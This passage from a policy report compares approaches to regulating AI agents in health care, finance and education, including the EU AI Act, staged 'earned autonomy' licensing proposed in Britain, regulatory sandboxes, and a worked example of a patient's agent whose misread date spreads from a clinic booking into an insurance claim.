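General frameworks have not replaced sector rules in either Europe or Singapore. The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses largely by field and leaves bill payments to payment law. In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator proposed its own AI risk guidelines for financial firms, and these also cover AI agents.

Freyer and colleagues argue that the EU Act doesn't fully address safety in health care because it isn't written for any one sector. For example, the Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but what counts as safe depends on what the system does. The course assistant can restore the old deadline, but if an agent controls an infusion pump, stopping the drug could kill the patient, and only someone who knows the drug can say what the agent should do.

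A general law on top of sector law also adds work. In *Exploring the complex nature of implementation of Artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, an interview study, one policy expert said of new AI laws, "I can hardly keep track of it all, let alone the physicians." The law firm Ashurst also notes that British and EU rules are growing apart, which will affect how companies that work in both places comply.

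### Temporary permissions

All three approaches require somebody to decide what the rules should be, and there is little evidence to guide them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, found 1,239 records in their search and included 58 sources. Only 12 of these evaluated systems that were agents in a strict sense, and some of that work was simulated. A regulator that wrote detailed permanent rules from this evidence would be guessing. A temporary permission limits how many people an agent can harm, produces data about real use, and ends unless somebody renews it, whereas a badly written law stays in force until somebody repeals it.

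Britain may adopt this approach for medical AI. The UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) presents the September recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. New models would receive authorisation in stages, starting under close supervision and tight limits and gaining fuller authorisation through their performance with real patients. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. The government promised a formal response.

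Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports a proposal from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare that oversight of AI agents should "mirror" the way regulators assess health professionals. Agents would have to prove themselves before taking on more complex work. In minutes from February, the Commission (2026) called a theoretical version of this idea "earned autonomy". Freyer and other researchers had suggested something similar as a long-term option, in an article that EKFZ for Digital Health's *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare* (2025) summarises. In the medium term, they preferred voluntary approval routes that rely on data from real use, with a return to the ordinary route for products whose providers misbehave.

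Medicine trains people by gradually widening what they may do under supervision, and it makes sense to treat agents the same way. But unlike a doctor, an agent may be running on a different model a month after it passes an assessment. A doctor who manages difficult cases well can also usually manage easy ones, but that is a less safe assumption about AI. A licence for a clinical agent should therefore lapse when the provider changes the model or adds an action, on the same terms as a certificate for a school's agent.

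Finance already has several test programmes. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox gives firms artificial data and technical help, and its AI Live Testing programme covers real use. The FCA planned to take a second group of firms into both in 2026 and to publish an evaluation of the live tests by the end of the year. Tests with artificial customers can show whether a bill-paying agent respects its spending limit, but only live use will show how criminals respond to the agent.

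Providers could release new abilities one at a time, even outside formal programmes. The law firm Wiggin reports that the DRCF has suggested this so that each ability can be monitored in real time. A provider might introduce the course assistant's ability to change deadlines in one term and its ability to grade in another.

The main limit on pilots is regulators' staff time. According to EKFZ for Digital Health, the researchers don't consider sandboxes a solution for widespread use, because sandboxes take up too much of that time. Utah already has about 40 proposals waiting. Pilots may also favour large institutions. HTN reports that the British scheme could rely on partnerships with healthcare providers that can demonstrate "AI readiness". A big teaching hospital might qualify easily, but an agent that works safely there may not be safe in a practice with two physicians and no IT department.

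Hong Kong has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators and pilots. In a November 2024 circular, its securities regulator classed AI-generated investment advice as high-risk and said it expects a person to check the output before it reaches the client. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, has let them test generative AI in a sandbox since 2024. Regulators can revise a circular much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But this approach needs an active regulator with technical staff, and schools, unlike banks, usually don't have one.

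### One agent in three sectors

A single task can illustrate the choice between sector rules and general ones. Suppose a patient in London asks her personal AI agent to get a rash looked at. The agent books a private dermatologist, pays the £220 fee and files a claim with her health insurer.

| Step | Main rules | Main regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Book the visit | Clinic standards and data protection; device law if the agent assesses her symptoms | Care Quality Commission, data protection regulator, possibly MHRA |
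| Pay the fee | Payment authorisation and authentication | FCA |
| File the claim | Insurance law; helping with claims can itself require authorisation | FCA |

Lewis Silkin notes that even a retail assistant could raise concerns for all four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The patient's agent also involves two health regulators outside the forum.

A clinic's booking form asks when a patient's rash began. Her AI agent finds an email from March in which she complains about it, and answers "March". The rash actually began in January, before her insurance started in February, and the policy excludes existing conditions. The agent puts March on the claim as well. The insurer sees that the claim matches the clinic's record and pays, but the two records aren't independent evidence because both dates come from the same misread email. Months later the patient tells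 the dermatologist that the rash began in January, and the insurer suspects her of fraud.

No single step looks seriously wrong. The clinic booked a suitable visit, the bank made a correct payment, and the insurer ran a normal check. The error became harmful because the agent carried a guess from health care into insurance, and each regulator would see only part of the record. A general rule could require agents to keep one log for the whole task and mark which answers the user has confirmed. The insurer would then have known to ask her about the date.

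Suppose the rash is a symptom of meningitis, and the patient needs an ambulance instead of an appointment on Thursday. The agent could identify itself, stay within its authority and keep a perfect log while she becomes critically ill. Preventing this requires a medical rule about what software must do when someone describes certain symptoms. Similarly, if the agent pays the clinic twice, payment law will be more useful than a general duty to manage risk.

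The example favours common rules for what an agent carries from one sector to another, such as its identity, authority and records. Each sector would still decide which actions are dangerous, who must approve them and who pays for mistakes. This doesn't necessarily require a general AI law, because regulators could agree on one identifier and one incident form and write both into their own rules. Wiggin reports that businesses told the DRCF they wanted common standards across regulators. But the DRCF doesn't include the health regulators, so it could not deliver such standards for the patient in this example.

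### Speed, gaps and costs

The table compares the four approaches. The ratings are rough, and a well-run version of a lower-rated approach could easily beat a badly run version of a higher-rated one.

| | Existing law | Amended sector rules | General framework | Temporary permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Months for guidance, years for legislation | Months if voluntary, years if binding | Months for each pilot |
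| Main gap | Rules that presume a person | Agents that cross sectors | Detail about each field | Everyone outside the pilots |
| Duplicated duties | Existing overlaps remain | Likely for providers that sell to several sectors | Likely if sector rules stay | Few within a pilot |
| Regulators' expertise | Strong on the field, often weak on AI | Strong on the field, can improve on AI | Strong on AI, weak on the field | Grows with each pilot |
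| Cost to small institutions | Interpreting old rules | Following new guidance | Depends on whether duties fall on providers | High for those that take part |

These approaches move at very different speeds. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main high-risk duties now start in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. The British health commission took a year to produce recommendations that the government may or may not accept. Utah went from passing its law in 2024 to a working pilot in about two years, and has been able to revise the terms as it learned more. A general law that takes six years to come into force will probably describe the agents that existed when it was proposed, unless lawmakers keep the technical detail in standards that are easier to update.

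Relying on existing law adds no rules, but it may still be expensive for a small institution, because somebody has to work out what the old rules mean for an agent. If the legal advice costs £15,000, a bank with five million customers pays 0.3p per customer, while a school with 500 pupils pays £30 per pupil. Clear guidance from a regulator would add a document to read but save the school most of that money. This is a good reason for regulators to reject UK Finance's advice to hold off on guidance, at least where small institutions have to use the rules.

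Education also has much less law to apply or amend. Holding agents to existing duties would do little to help an American student with a wrong grade, because few such duties exist.

British schools are in a similar position, though exam boards and data protection law cover part of what they do. None of the four DRCF regulators supervises teaching. Loosemore knows of no senior official who has published a position on how the British government will respond to agents that use public services, which include state schools and most health care. He worries that if the government waits, technology companies will set the norms.

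A general framework therefore adds most where sector rules offer the least protection. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a student whose essay is marked by an agent will have several protections that no education law gives her now, including logs and a person with the authority to overrule the mark. The bank's customer will get neither of these from the Act, but her bank must already refund her.
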